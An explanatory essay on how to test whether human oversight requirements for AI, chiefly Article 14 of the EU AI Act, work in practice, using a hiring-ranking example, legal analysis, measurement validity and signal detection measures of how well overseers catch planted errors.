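# How to test whether a legal design requirement for AI, such as human oversight, works in practice

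## What the law asks for and why its effect has to be tested

Human oversight of an AI system means that assigned people monitor the system while it runs and intervene to reduce its risks. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that develop AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit or medical devices, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. This is a design requirement, a legal rule about how a company must build a product. Finding out whether a product meets such a requirement takes legal interpretation as well as evidence from experiments with the people who do the overseeing, records from systems in daily use, studies of the organisations involved, and technical tests of the software.

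Suppose that 400 people apply for a job and an AI system ranks them. A recruiter reads the top twenty applications, swaps two candidates and approves the shortlist. The log records that a human looked at the ranking, changed it and signed it off. It would look the same whether the recruiter had corrected a real mistake, such as a candidate being marked down for a year of parental leave, or had swapped two names on a whim. The log also holds nothing about the 380 applications that nobody opened, and if the system had ranked every applicant with a foreign degree at the bottom, those applicants would be among the 380. Testing whether this review is the oversight that the law means requires comparing what the recruiter does when the ranking is wrong with what the recruiter does when it is right.

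### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

The AI Act reserves its strictest product rules, including human oversight, for high-risk AI systems, which are systems in categories the Act lists. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design and develop these systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Because of the word "can", the developer must supply a system that a suitable recruiter could oversee well, but does not have to guarantee that every recruiter will. The Act does not define "effectively".

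The second paragraph gives the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. It emphasises risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met. The errors left for the recruiter are therefore largely ones that the developer's quality checks missed, so an overseer who catches only blatant mistakes may add little.

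Paragraph 4 then lists five things that the people doing the overseeing must be in a position to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, which for the recruiter might mean knowing whether a score of 82 predicts performance in the job or measures resemblance to past hires;
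- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar.

An inspector can check much of (d) and (e) by looking at whether the product has an override control. Points (a) to (c) concern the thinking of people the developer will probably never meet. Point (b) requires only awareness of automation bias, and a person can be aware of it and still approve a wrong ranking. Nobody can tell from reading a warning in the manual whether it will help, because that depends on how it changes people's behaviour.

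Article 14 contains one numerical rule. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum uses. For every other high-risk system, the Act does not specify how many people must oversee it, how much time they get or what share of errors they should catch.

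The Act divides the work between two organisations, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. The annotated text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives both definitions in full. In the hiring case, the software vendor is the provider and the recruiter's employer is the deployer. The recruiter is the overseer, the person assigned to monitor the system and intervene when needed.

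The provider must design for human oversight by building measures into the system, specifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties, which mainly concern people. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. Beyond these duties, it is free to organise its own staff.

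Each half of this arrangement depends on the other. A clear interface is little help to a recruiter who has forty seconds per application and a manager who dislikes overrides, and even a well-trained recruiter with plenty of time can do little if the interface hides applications ranked below twenty. If a trial with real users goes badly, somebody still has to work out whether the product or the workplace was at fault, because the law holds a different organisation responsible for each. Deployers do not always consider whether their half works in practice. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a trade association for privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume that it documents their oversight, even though the chart doesn't show whether the person assigned to the job can do it.

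None of these duties binds anyone yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment of 8 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), postponed them, partly because the technical standards detailing the requirements were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that buys ranking software in 2026 may therefore never come under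 Article 14 if the software is not significantly redesigned. Researchers have no compliance records to study so far, so most evidence has to come from comparable settings.

### A human present, or a human who can correct

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016). The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR*).

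Whether the rule applies depends on the word "solely". The Irish Data Protection Commission explains in its public guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, that processing is automated when it happens without human intervention. On that reading, an employer could easily avoid the rule by having a recruiter click "approve".

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use this contrast to separate two human roles. A person "in the loop" must contribute before any decision can be issued. A person "on the loop" can stop or change decisions that the system produces by default. They argue that Article 22, as worded, depends on whether a human was present in the decision chain, so a person in the loop satisfies it even by rubber-stamping everything. Article 14 depends on whether the human was effective as an overseer, which requires that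 the person's power to stop or change decisions works. They therefore define an overseer as someone who is not just assigned the role but systematically prepared and placed to monitor operations and intervene so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. They concede that it is hard to decide how much reduction counts as substantial, because there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

The recruiter is hard to classify under this distinction. No shortlist goes out without the recruiter's approval, so the recruiter is a gate, but the employer also relies on the recruiter to notice when the ranking goes wrong. Baum and Laux call this role duality and treat it as a design problem, because a person who helps to run a process has less distance from it. The case is unlikely to be rare, since point (b) of Article 14(4) specifically mentions systems that give people recommendations for their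 own decisions. In hiring, lending and medicine, the overseer will often be the same person who has to get the decision made.

The two laws are also harder to separate in practice than on paper. Data protection regulators have read Article 22 as still covering decisions that a human merely rubber-stamps. In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so a ranking might be one too if the recruiter relies on it heavily enough. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has since written the stricter reading into statute. Under the new Article 22A, *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Each of these steps closes a loophole, but someone now has to establish as a matter of fact whether the human involvement was meaningful.

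The wording of Article 22 could still change in the EU. A separate reform package, also called the Digital Omnibus, originally included a proposal to loosen it. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the member states' first compromise draft dropped that proposal. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but talks on a final text have to wait until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

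### Green's challenge

For a long time policymakers treated the value of a human check as obvious. Ben Green's 2021 review, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, did the most to challenge this assumption. Green collected 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight when public bodies use algorithms. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm's recommendation, and some go further and require human input to be "meaningful".

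He found two flaws. First, the available research suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Much of the trouble is automation bias, which produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when the recruiter never looks at a strong applicant whom the software ranked 300th. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, as when the recruiter interviews a weak applicant because the software ranked her third. Second, if the human check does not work, requiring one makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame for harm away from themselves. On this account, a useless safeguard is worse than none, because without it the agency might have hesitated to adopt the algorithm.

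He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, which would mean testing that oversight before deployment. The agency would then submit its justification for democratic public review and could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Green's critique applies less strongly to Article 14 than to rules that a human presence alone can satisfy, such as a restriction on "solely" automated decisions. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and places a duty on the company that controls the interface. Evidence that people have overseen badly under existing arrangements also doesn't prove that no better arrangement exists; a different display, more time or a smaller caseload might change the result. And Green's remedy fits public agencies better than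 private firms, since no democratic body reviews an employer's recruiting software. But his central complaint still applies to Article 14. A legislature that requires effective oversight assumes it is achievable for the systems in question, and for any particular system that may be false.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy, from the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence to state bills that require human review.

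### Why reading the text is not enough

Testing whether oversight works requires knowing what it is supposed to achieve, and the AI Act gives little help with this. Ljubiša Metikoš, a legal researcher, made this point in Verfassungsblog's *An Interdisciplinary Toolbox for Researching the AI-Act* (2023), while the Act was still a proposal. The second paragraph of Article 14 describes the purpose of oversight in terms of "health, safety or fundamental rights", which covers nearly everything. The same words apply to hospitals, border posts and courtrooms, where a human check serves quite different ends. The final Act is just as broad.

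Courts and regulators will define the law's vague terms over time, as they do with words such as "reasonable" in other statutes. The 2026 amendment also provides for Commission guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. But even a fully settled definition would leave open whether this recruiter, using this software, meets it.

Metikoš proposes a division of labour in which normative research comes first and sets the goal, taking judges who use AI as his example. Researchers can draw on other law to set this goal. The European Convention on Human Rights, for instance, guarantees an independent and impartial judge. If we read that guarantee together with the clause on automation bias, one purpose of oversight in court is to protect judges' independence by keeping them from following AI output uncritically. Researchers can also draw on sources outside the law, such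 as ethical charters or philosophical accounts of a good judge's virtues, provided they say openly which perspective they are using.

What counts as success depends on the goal of oversight. If oversight in hiring is meant to prevent discrimination, the recruiter may do better with statistics on who gets shortlisted than with individual files, because a skewed pattern is hard to see one application at a time. If it is meant to ensure that a person considers every applicant, someone has to read the files even if the reading never catches an error. Experiments can't determine which of these two goals to choose.

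Once the goal is fixed, researchers can test which measures reach it through interviews, surveys, ethnography, case studies or experiments. Metikoš's example is a pilot that Manuela van der Put ran at the Dutch court in 's-Hertogenbosch. She interviewed the paralegals who used her AI system and found that they distrusted it and often preferred not to use it. Metikoš suggests that one could use this finding to question whether courts need a clause on automation bias. The pilot is weak evidence for that, because the users were paralegals and not judges, interviews record only what people report about their habits, and distrust of an unfamiliar tool may fade once it has been right for a few months. But the pilot does show that oversight can fail in ways other than over-reliance, since a person who ignores the system isn't correcting it either.

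Computer scientists do the third part of the work, which is to turn goals and findings into working systems and check them. Metikoš points to two precedents. Helberger and colleagues took the policy ideal of diversity in people's news exposure, defined it in light of several philosophical theories, and derived parameters and benchmarks for the software that recommends articles. Harambam and colleagues had people think aloud while trying different controls for a news recommender, to see which interface best served given normative aims. If users misunderstand a control in a test, the developer revises the interface, and sometimes the lawyer has to reconsider the goal. Both precedents come from news recommendation, where readers can skip a poor suggestion themselves, whereas a job applicant whom the software wrongly ranks 300th depends on the recruiter to notice.

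## Turning a legal provision into something that can be measured

Once lawyers and researchers have agreed on what oversight is for, they still have to operationalise it, which means turning the abstract legal term into something people can observe and measure. For Article 14, this takes five decisions.

The researcher first states the purpose of the oversight. Suppose the recruiter's job as overseer is to stop the software from marking people down for having a foreign degree. The researcher then names the concept that serves this purpose, here the recruiter's ability to notice unjustified low scores. A poor choice of concept undermines the later steps. Counting the shortlists the recruiter approved, for instance, would show only that a human was present, which Baum and Laux distinguish from oversight.

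Next, the researcher chooses an indicator, something observable that stands in for the concept. For example, the researcher could insert known mistakes into the system's outputs and measure the share that the recruiter flags. The researcher then sets a threshold for passing, say 16 out of 20, and specifies the users, task and setting to which the verdict applies. If experienced recruiters flag 16 out of 20 mistakes while reviewing 60 applications in a morning, that does not show how well a trainee would do with 400 to review by Friday. The verdict also does not hold indefinitely, and Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that nobody has settled how often to repeat such a test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

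### What an overseer needs

Naming the concept is hard for Article 14 because the Act leaves "effective" undefined. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim of reducing risk and work out what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions, and an effective overseer has to meet all of them:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can change the system's operation or its effects. A broken stop button, or an override that the organisation routinely ignores, gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option".
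- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on a course of action and follow through. Someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lack this simply because the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could meet the other three conditions and use them to push applicants of colour down the list.

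They argue that a person who has power, knowledge and self-control with respect to a risk is morally responsible for dealing with it. They therefore sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

Most of these conditions have a counterpart in Article 14(4). Sterz and colleagues match the abilities to override and stop the system with causal power and self-control, and the abilities to understand the system and interpret its output with epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias bears on both epistemic access and self-control. Intentions have almost no counterpart, since the law regulates what people do. This gap matters in hiring, where a recruiter may be told to invite only the best candidates but be able to correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. A vendor won't detect this conflict of roles by testing its product on volunteers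 who have no such instructions. Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but never its input, although a recruiter may need to know what went into a score to judge it.

The four conditions alone are not enough to measure whether oversight works. Sterz and colleagues treat knowledge as sufficient when the overseer knows enough to achieve the objective, so often the only way to test it is to see whether the overseer catches the error. The conditions are more useful for diagnosing why oversight fails. If a recruiter misses most of the planted errors, a researcher can add information to the screen, shorten the shift or remove a quota, one change at a time, and see which one helps. The result also indicates whether the provider or the deployer has to act.

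### Three meanings of "effective"

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's work into monitoring and intervention. One of its examples is an AI system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and inaccurate transcripts can lower an applicant's score.

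Monitoring this system has three preconditions. The relevant information has to be available, for instance as a warning about transcription errors. The recruiter has to notice the warning among everything else on the screen, and then interpret it correctly, realising that a score of 41 based on a garbled transcript is poor evidence about the applicant. Intervention has two preconditions. The recruiter must be capable of acting, which takes authority, skill and willingness, and the action must be feasible, which here means having time to watch the video and judge the applicant unaided. A researcher should check these in order, because if the warning never appeared, the researcher can't learn from the trial whether the recruiter would have acted on it.

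Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person steps in when the system is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, well enough that the two together outperform either alone.

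An invented example shows how much these can differ. The system recommends inviting or rejecting each of 400 applicants and is correct for 360 of them. Each of two recruiters, working alone, would be correct for 320. Another ten videos have no sound, so the system does not score them, but both recruiters handle them well.

| | Wrong recommendations corrected (of 40) | Correct recommendations overturned (of 360) | Right decisions (of 400) |
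|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | – | – | 360 |
| Either recruiter alone | – | – | 320 |
| Recruiter A with the system | 30 | 50 | 340 |
| Recruiter B with the system | 12 | 2 | 370 |

Both recruiters pass on handover. If error detection requires correcting at least half of the wrong recommendations, A passes and B fails. On synergy, B passes and A fails, because B and the system together do better than the system alone, while A and the system together do worse. So the three meanings can't be strictly ranked by difficulty, even though synergy is supposed to be the most demanding. B's success may also do little for the people oversight is meant to protect, because most of the 28 wrong recommendations B leaves in place could concern applicants who speak English as a second language.

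Article 14 doesn't specify which of these meanings applies. It refers to the ability to bring the system to a safe halt, which resembles handover, and the ability to notice anomalies, which resembles error detection. It doesn't require the person and the machine together to outperform the machine alone. But an overseer who introduces more errors than they remove is hardly minimising risk, so A's result would be hard to defend unless the errors A corrected were much more serious than the ones A caused.

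### Indicators for the five abilities

Langer, Lazar and Baum expect compliance testing to fall between two extremes. At one end, an auditor works through a checklist with items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training. At the other, researchers observe overseers at work and record whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) maps the Act's requirements to verification methods, and its items vary widely in difficulty. One is to confirm that an operator can take control at any time, which an assessor could often do in an afternoon. Another is to assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, which is most of what a full study would have to find out.

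The table below applies this contrast to the recruiter. The weak indicators show that a measure is in place, and the stronger ones show what the recruiter can do with it.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Weak indicator | Stronger indicator | What each misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | A training certificate | The recruiter spots planted malfunctions, such as a batch of garbled transcripts | The certificate misses whether the recruiter can apply the training. The test misses malfunctions that nobody thought to plant. |
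| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | A signed statement that the recruiter has read a warning | The recruiter judges comparable applications with a correct score, a wrong score and no score | The statement misses whether behaviour changes. The comparison misses how reliance grows after months of accurate scores. |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | A manual that explains the score | The recruiter explains what the score does and doesn't support in cases with known answers | The manual misses whether anyone understands it. The test misses whether the recruiter interprets as well with forty seconds per application. |
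| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | An override control in the product | The recruiter overrides wrong scores in test cases and keeps correct ones | The control misses whether anyone dares to use it. The test misses pressure from a manager who dislikes overrides. |
| (e) Intervene or bring the system to a safe halt | A stop button in the specification | An unannounced drill that times how long the recruiter takes to halt a faulty system | The button misses whether the recruiter knows when to press it. The drill misses what the halt costs the applicants. |

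Some weak indicators may even reward features that make oversight worse. An auditor might give credit for a feature that explains each score, but Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) warn in *Better together?*, a legal analysis of oversight and fairness, that people tend not to engage with explanations and instead take them as general evidence that a system is competent. An explanation can then increase trust in a malfunctioning system.

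The word "safe" makes the stop button requirement hard to measure. A factory robot is safe when it stands still, but a working group on hiring found it hard to define a safe state for systems that don't act in real time. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records this finding in its report of a 2025 research seminar. Stopping the ranking software leaves 400 applicants waiting, and the recruiter may then fall back on reading whichever applications arrived first.

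Stronger indicators cost more because they require people who can run user studies. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using a checklist first and adding an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result even when the oversight is useless. Basing the decision to run the test on the size of the possible harm would be safer.

### Measuring the right thing

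In the row on automation bias, point (b) requires only awareness, but the stronger indicator measures how much the recruiter relies on the score. Construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the intended concept, depends on which concept the researcher has in mind.

A vendor might train fifty recruiters to recognise automation bias and find that the share of quiz questions they answer correctly rises from 55 to 95 percent. In test cases, the recruiters might still accept 40 percent of the wrong rankings, the same as before the course. The quiz may measure awareness very well, but it is not a valid measure of resistance to wrong advice. The vendor could argue that it has satisfied the wording of point (b), but it would still have no evidence that the recruiters oversee the system more effectively, which is what the first paragraph of Article 14 is about. Sterz and colleagues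 find point (b) out of place for a related reason, since automation bias is only one of many psychological factors that affect an overseer, such as exhaustion and motivation.

Counting how often recruiters disagree with the software doesn't solve the problem, because disagreement would also rise if the course had made them distrust every score, like the court paralegals in the pilot that Verfassungsblog described. A valid measure has to separate objections to wrong outputs from objections to correct ones, which hit rates and signal detection are meant to do. Researchers can also check a measure by comparing groups that should differ. If recruiters with ten years' experience score no better than people who have never read a job application, the test probably doesn't measure the ability to judge applicants.

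### How researchers operationalised news diversity

Research on news recommenders shows each step in turning a policy ideal into a formula. In *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018) observed that diversity is a means to an end, so nobody can measure it well without saying what it is for. They set out three purposes, each with its own indicators.

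If diversity serves individual autonomy, readers should know their options and be able to choose among them. A developer could measure how people navigate the site and how often they adjust their recommendation settings. If it serves public deliberation, readers should encounter opposing arguments, and the developer could measure how much they engage with political views they don't share. On an adversarial view of democracy, diversity should challenge dominant opinions, so the developer would measure how visible minority voices are.

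Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, turned a similar scheme with four models of democracy into five metrics. Their metric for the balance of opinions compares two distributions:

$$\text{Representation} = \sum_{o} p(o)\,\log\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$$

Here q(o) is the share of a reader's recommendations that express opinion o, and p(o) is the share that opinion should have. A score of zero means a perfect match. Choosing p is a political decision. Under a participatory model, recommendations should mirror the opinions in the available articles, while under a deliberative model, every opinion should get an equal share. Under a critical model, the researchers invert the distribution so that rare opinions get the most space.

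Suppose that 80 percent of the available articles favour a policy and 20 percent oppose it, and that a reader's recommendations show the same split. With natural logarithms, these recommendations score 0 under the participatory model of democracy, which means they fit it perfectly. They score about 0.22 under the deliberative model and about 0.83 under the critical model, by whose standard they are badly skewed.

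Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics still have validity problems. Their Activation metric is meant to capture whether articles inspire readers to act, but it measures the emotional strength of the text, on the assumption that readers will respond in kind. Their Alternative Voices metric counts mentions of people from minority groups, even when those mentions are hostile. They describe the metrics as an initial outline and leave much of the work on validity to later research. Researchers testing oversight make the same kind of choice when they decide which errors to plant. The same recruiter could get very different results on a test full of arithmetic slips than on one full of discriminatory rankings.

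### Fairness, dignity and accountability

A planted error is a useful test only if everyone agrees that it is an error, and people often disagree about what is fair. Corrêa and colleagues count five mentions of fairness in the AI Act but no definition in its binding text, although a recital in the non-binding preamble associates it with equal access and the absence of discriminatory impacts. They distinguish individual fairness, where people with the same attributes get similar predictions, from group fairness, where different demographic groups get proportionally similar outcomes.

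These two definitions can conflict in hiring. Suppose 300 applicants have domestic degrees and half of them have the required experience, while 100 have foreign degrees and a quarter of them have it. If the software shortlists exactly the people with the experience, it treats similar applicants alike, but it shortlists 50 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second. A recruiter who adds 25 less experienced applicants with foreign degrees equalises the rates, but then applicants who equally lack the experience get different results. Whether the recruiter corrected an error or made one depends on which definition is used, so there is no ground truth, or agreed right answer, against which to score the recruiter. Langer, Lazar and Baum ask whether a fairness monitoring tool has succeeded if it detects only one type of violation, and the same question applies to a human overseer.

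Researchers can still test part of this by planting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnic background but receive different scores. Very few people would defend that difference. Passing shows that a recruiter catches blatant discrimination, but not that they handle contested cases well. For contested cases, researchers can report results under each definition separately, or measure whether the recruiter notices the pattern and refers it to someone with authority to decide. They also need to test whoever does the relevant monitoring. In the hiring example by Gaube and colleagues, a technician rather than the recruiter watches fairness statistics across groups of applicants.

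Some aims of oversight have little to do with accuracy. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) lists dignity, legitimacy and accountability among the values that oversight can promote, and Corrêa and colleagues add empathy. A perfectly accurate system could still reject an applicant without anyone being answerable for the decision. How far Article 14 covers these aims is debatable, because its second paragraph mentions only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Dignity is a right under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so there is a strong case for including it. The case for accountability is weaker, and Corrêa and colleagues concede that the Act does not focus on it.

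For accountability, a researcher could check whether a rejected applicant can reach a named person who is able to explain the decision and change it. The conditions from Sterz and colleagues also apply, because naming a recruiter as the responsible person only moves the blame if that recruiter lacks the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a wrong rejection. Dignity and empathy are harder to measure. A researcher could start by asking applicants whether they felt respected, but their answers may be a poor measure of oversight. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* notes that people are more likely to trust an AI system when they hear that a human is involved, and a clerk with no power to change the decision could reassure them just as well. *Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020) accepts that democratic values are sometimes not directly measurable, and the same is probably true of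 dignity. In that case, interviews and a reasoned legal judgement are better evidence than a made-up score.

### Who may set the threshold

Even with a good indicator, someone has to decide what level of oversight is enough. If recruiter A corrects 30 of 40 wrong recommendations, ten applicants are still harmed by a mistake, and no experiment can determine whether that is acceptable. Sterz and colleagues explicitly leave the question open. According to Langer and colleagues' summary, the legal working group at the 2025 seminar concluded that legal criteria alone can't determine whether oversight is effective, and that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight needs a normative judgement.

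Vrijenhoek and colleagues let media companies choose between models of democracy, which makes sense for a free press. The same approach would not work for hiring, because an employer has no comparable right to decide how much discrimination its applicants must accept. The provider still has to propose a threshold, since Article 14 requires it to identify oversight measures that match the risks, but it has an interest in setting a low one. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards virtually any implementation could count as compliant, and that a company can justify any approach in hindsight as the best possible. A provider should therefore set its threshold and write down its reasons before it sees the results.

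The deployer knows things that the provider doesn't, such as who applies and how much time recruiters get. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the two should work out the oversight measures together before first use, although the Act doesn't explicitly require this. A deployer can reasonably demand more than the provider proposed. But the legislature, not either company, decides what the law requires. Where the Act sets no number, the courts decide, and Sterz and colleagues expect them to review oversight case by case even where technical standards exist.

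Researchers have no special authority over the threshold either, but they can show the drawbacks of each option. A study might report that requiring recruiters to catch 90 percent of planted errors instead of 75 percent doubles the time per application and leads them to overturn more correct rankings. If researchers publish the full results and not just a pass or fail, a court that prefers a different threshold can apply it to the same data.

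## Measuring how well an overseer catches errors

A recruiter who is good at spotting mistakes will catch most wrong scores, but so will a recruiter who objects to nearly every score. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose telling the two apart with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. They consider reliable error detection crucial for effective oversight and count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones.

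### Ability and readiness to object

Each output is either correct or wrong, and the overseer either accepts it or objects. That gives four possible outcomes:

| | Overseer objects | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Output is correct | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they object to. A test has to include both wrong and correct outputs, because if every output is wrong, an overseer can get a perfect hit rate by rejecting them all unread.

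The theory assumes that each output strikes the overseer as more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong scores look plausible and some correct ones look odd. The overseer objects to anything above a certain level of suspicion. From the two rates, a researcher can calculate how far apart the groups are for this overseer, which is the sensitivity (d′), and where the overseer draws the line, which is the response bias (c):

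$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\,]$$

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into about 1 and 16 percent into about −1. An overseer with a d′ of 0 can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Overseers with a positive c are reluctant to object, and those with a negative c object readily.

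The percentage of correct answers depends both on how well people can tell two things apart and on how readily they say "yes". *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two imaginary people in a memory test. The first recognises 84 percent of the faces shown earlier and mistakes 16 percent of the new ones for old. The second recognises 98 percent of the old faces but also mistakes half of the new ones for old. Their average scores are 84 and 74 percent, yet both have a d′ of about 2. Their memories are equally good, but the second person says "yes" more readily.

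Recruiters A and B, from the invented example of 400 applicants, are also more alike than their results suggested. A corrected 30 of 40 wrong recommendations and overturned 50 of 360 correct ones, which gives a d′ of 1.76 and a c of 0.21. B corrected 12 and overturned 2, which gives a d′ of 2.01 and a c of 1.53. B is therefore far more reluctant to object (higher c) but at least as good at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones (d′). B's lead in d′ is fragile, since they would have tied if B had overturned four correct recommendations instead of two. Finding out why B holds back would probably help more than teaching B to recognise errors. The reason might be a manager who dislikes overrides.

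An employer can't learn any of this from the override rate alone. Suppose that 40 of 400 recommendations are wrong. One recruiter overrides exactly those 40. Another overrides 40 at random, and on average changes four wrong recommendations and 36 correct ones. Both have an override rate of 10 percent. In general,

$$\text{override rate} = p \times \text{hit rate} + (1-p) \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

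where p is the share of outputs that are wrong. Many combinations of p and the two rates produce the same total, so a rising override rate could mean better oversight, a worse system or a more suspicious recruiter. Overall accuracy can mislead in a similar way. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes people who perform equally well with two designs of AI assistance but demand different amounts of evidence before they decide, and expertise in the subject did not protect them from this shift.

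### A test with planted errors

To calculate a hit rate, a researcher has to know which outputs are wrong, and the simplest way is to insert the errors deliberately. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, did this with an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5, without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each on a five-point scale, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that they had changed any scores.

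Dong and colleagues planted 34 errors and later threw out eight as invalid, having screened out cases where the experts' consensus was unclear or where spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. Of the remaining 26, the experts caught 44 percent, counting an agreement of 1 or 2 as an objection. They also objected to 10 percent of 80 correct outputs. Since z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28,

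$$d' = -0.15 - (-1.28) = 1.13$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(-0.15 - 1.28) \approx 0.72$$

The experts could tell wrong scores from correct ones to a moderate degree, and they tended to let doubtful ones pass.

Dong and colleagues also used the whole agreement scale to calculate the area under the curve, a measure of sensitivity that doesn't depend on a cutoff between agreement and disagreement. The area was 0.77, meaning that a planted error got lower agreement than a correct output 77 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Wixted considers this measure more robust than d′ for applied work, because d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width. The assumption makes little difference here, since a d′ of 1.13 implies an area of 0.79.

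The 44 percent depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted. The experts caught 29 percent of the scores that were two points off, 41 percent of those three points off and 55 percent of those four points off. If the researchers had planted only four-point errors, the detection rate would have been considerably higher. The experts also caught 51 percent of the scores that were too high but only 40 percent of those that were too low. If recruiters show the same pattern, that is a problem for oversight meant to catch unjustified low scores.

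The experts revised 21 percent of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, only slightly more than the 17 percent they revised where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a bad output without changing their own rating. That was often the right response, because they had already rated the video themselves and a bad AI score gave them no reason to change their minds. But if a recruiter who starts from the AI's ranking notices a wrong score and does nothing, the score stands. A test of oversight should therefore record separately whether the overseer noticed the error, whether they acted on it, and whether they corrected it. An overseer might act but still leave the score badly wrong, for example by changing it from 41 to 45 when the applicant deserved 80.

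### From test results to a real caseload

Suppose that overseers with the EduPanel experts' rates review 10,000 outputs, of which 2 percent are wrong.

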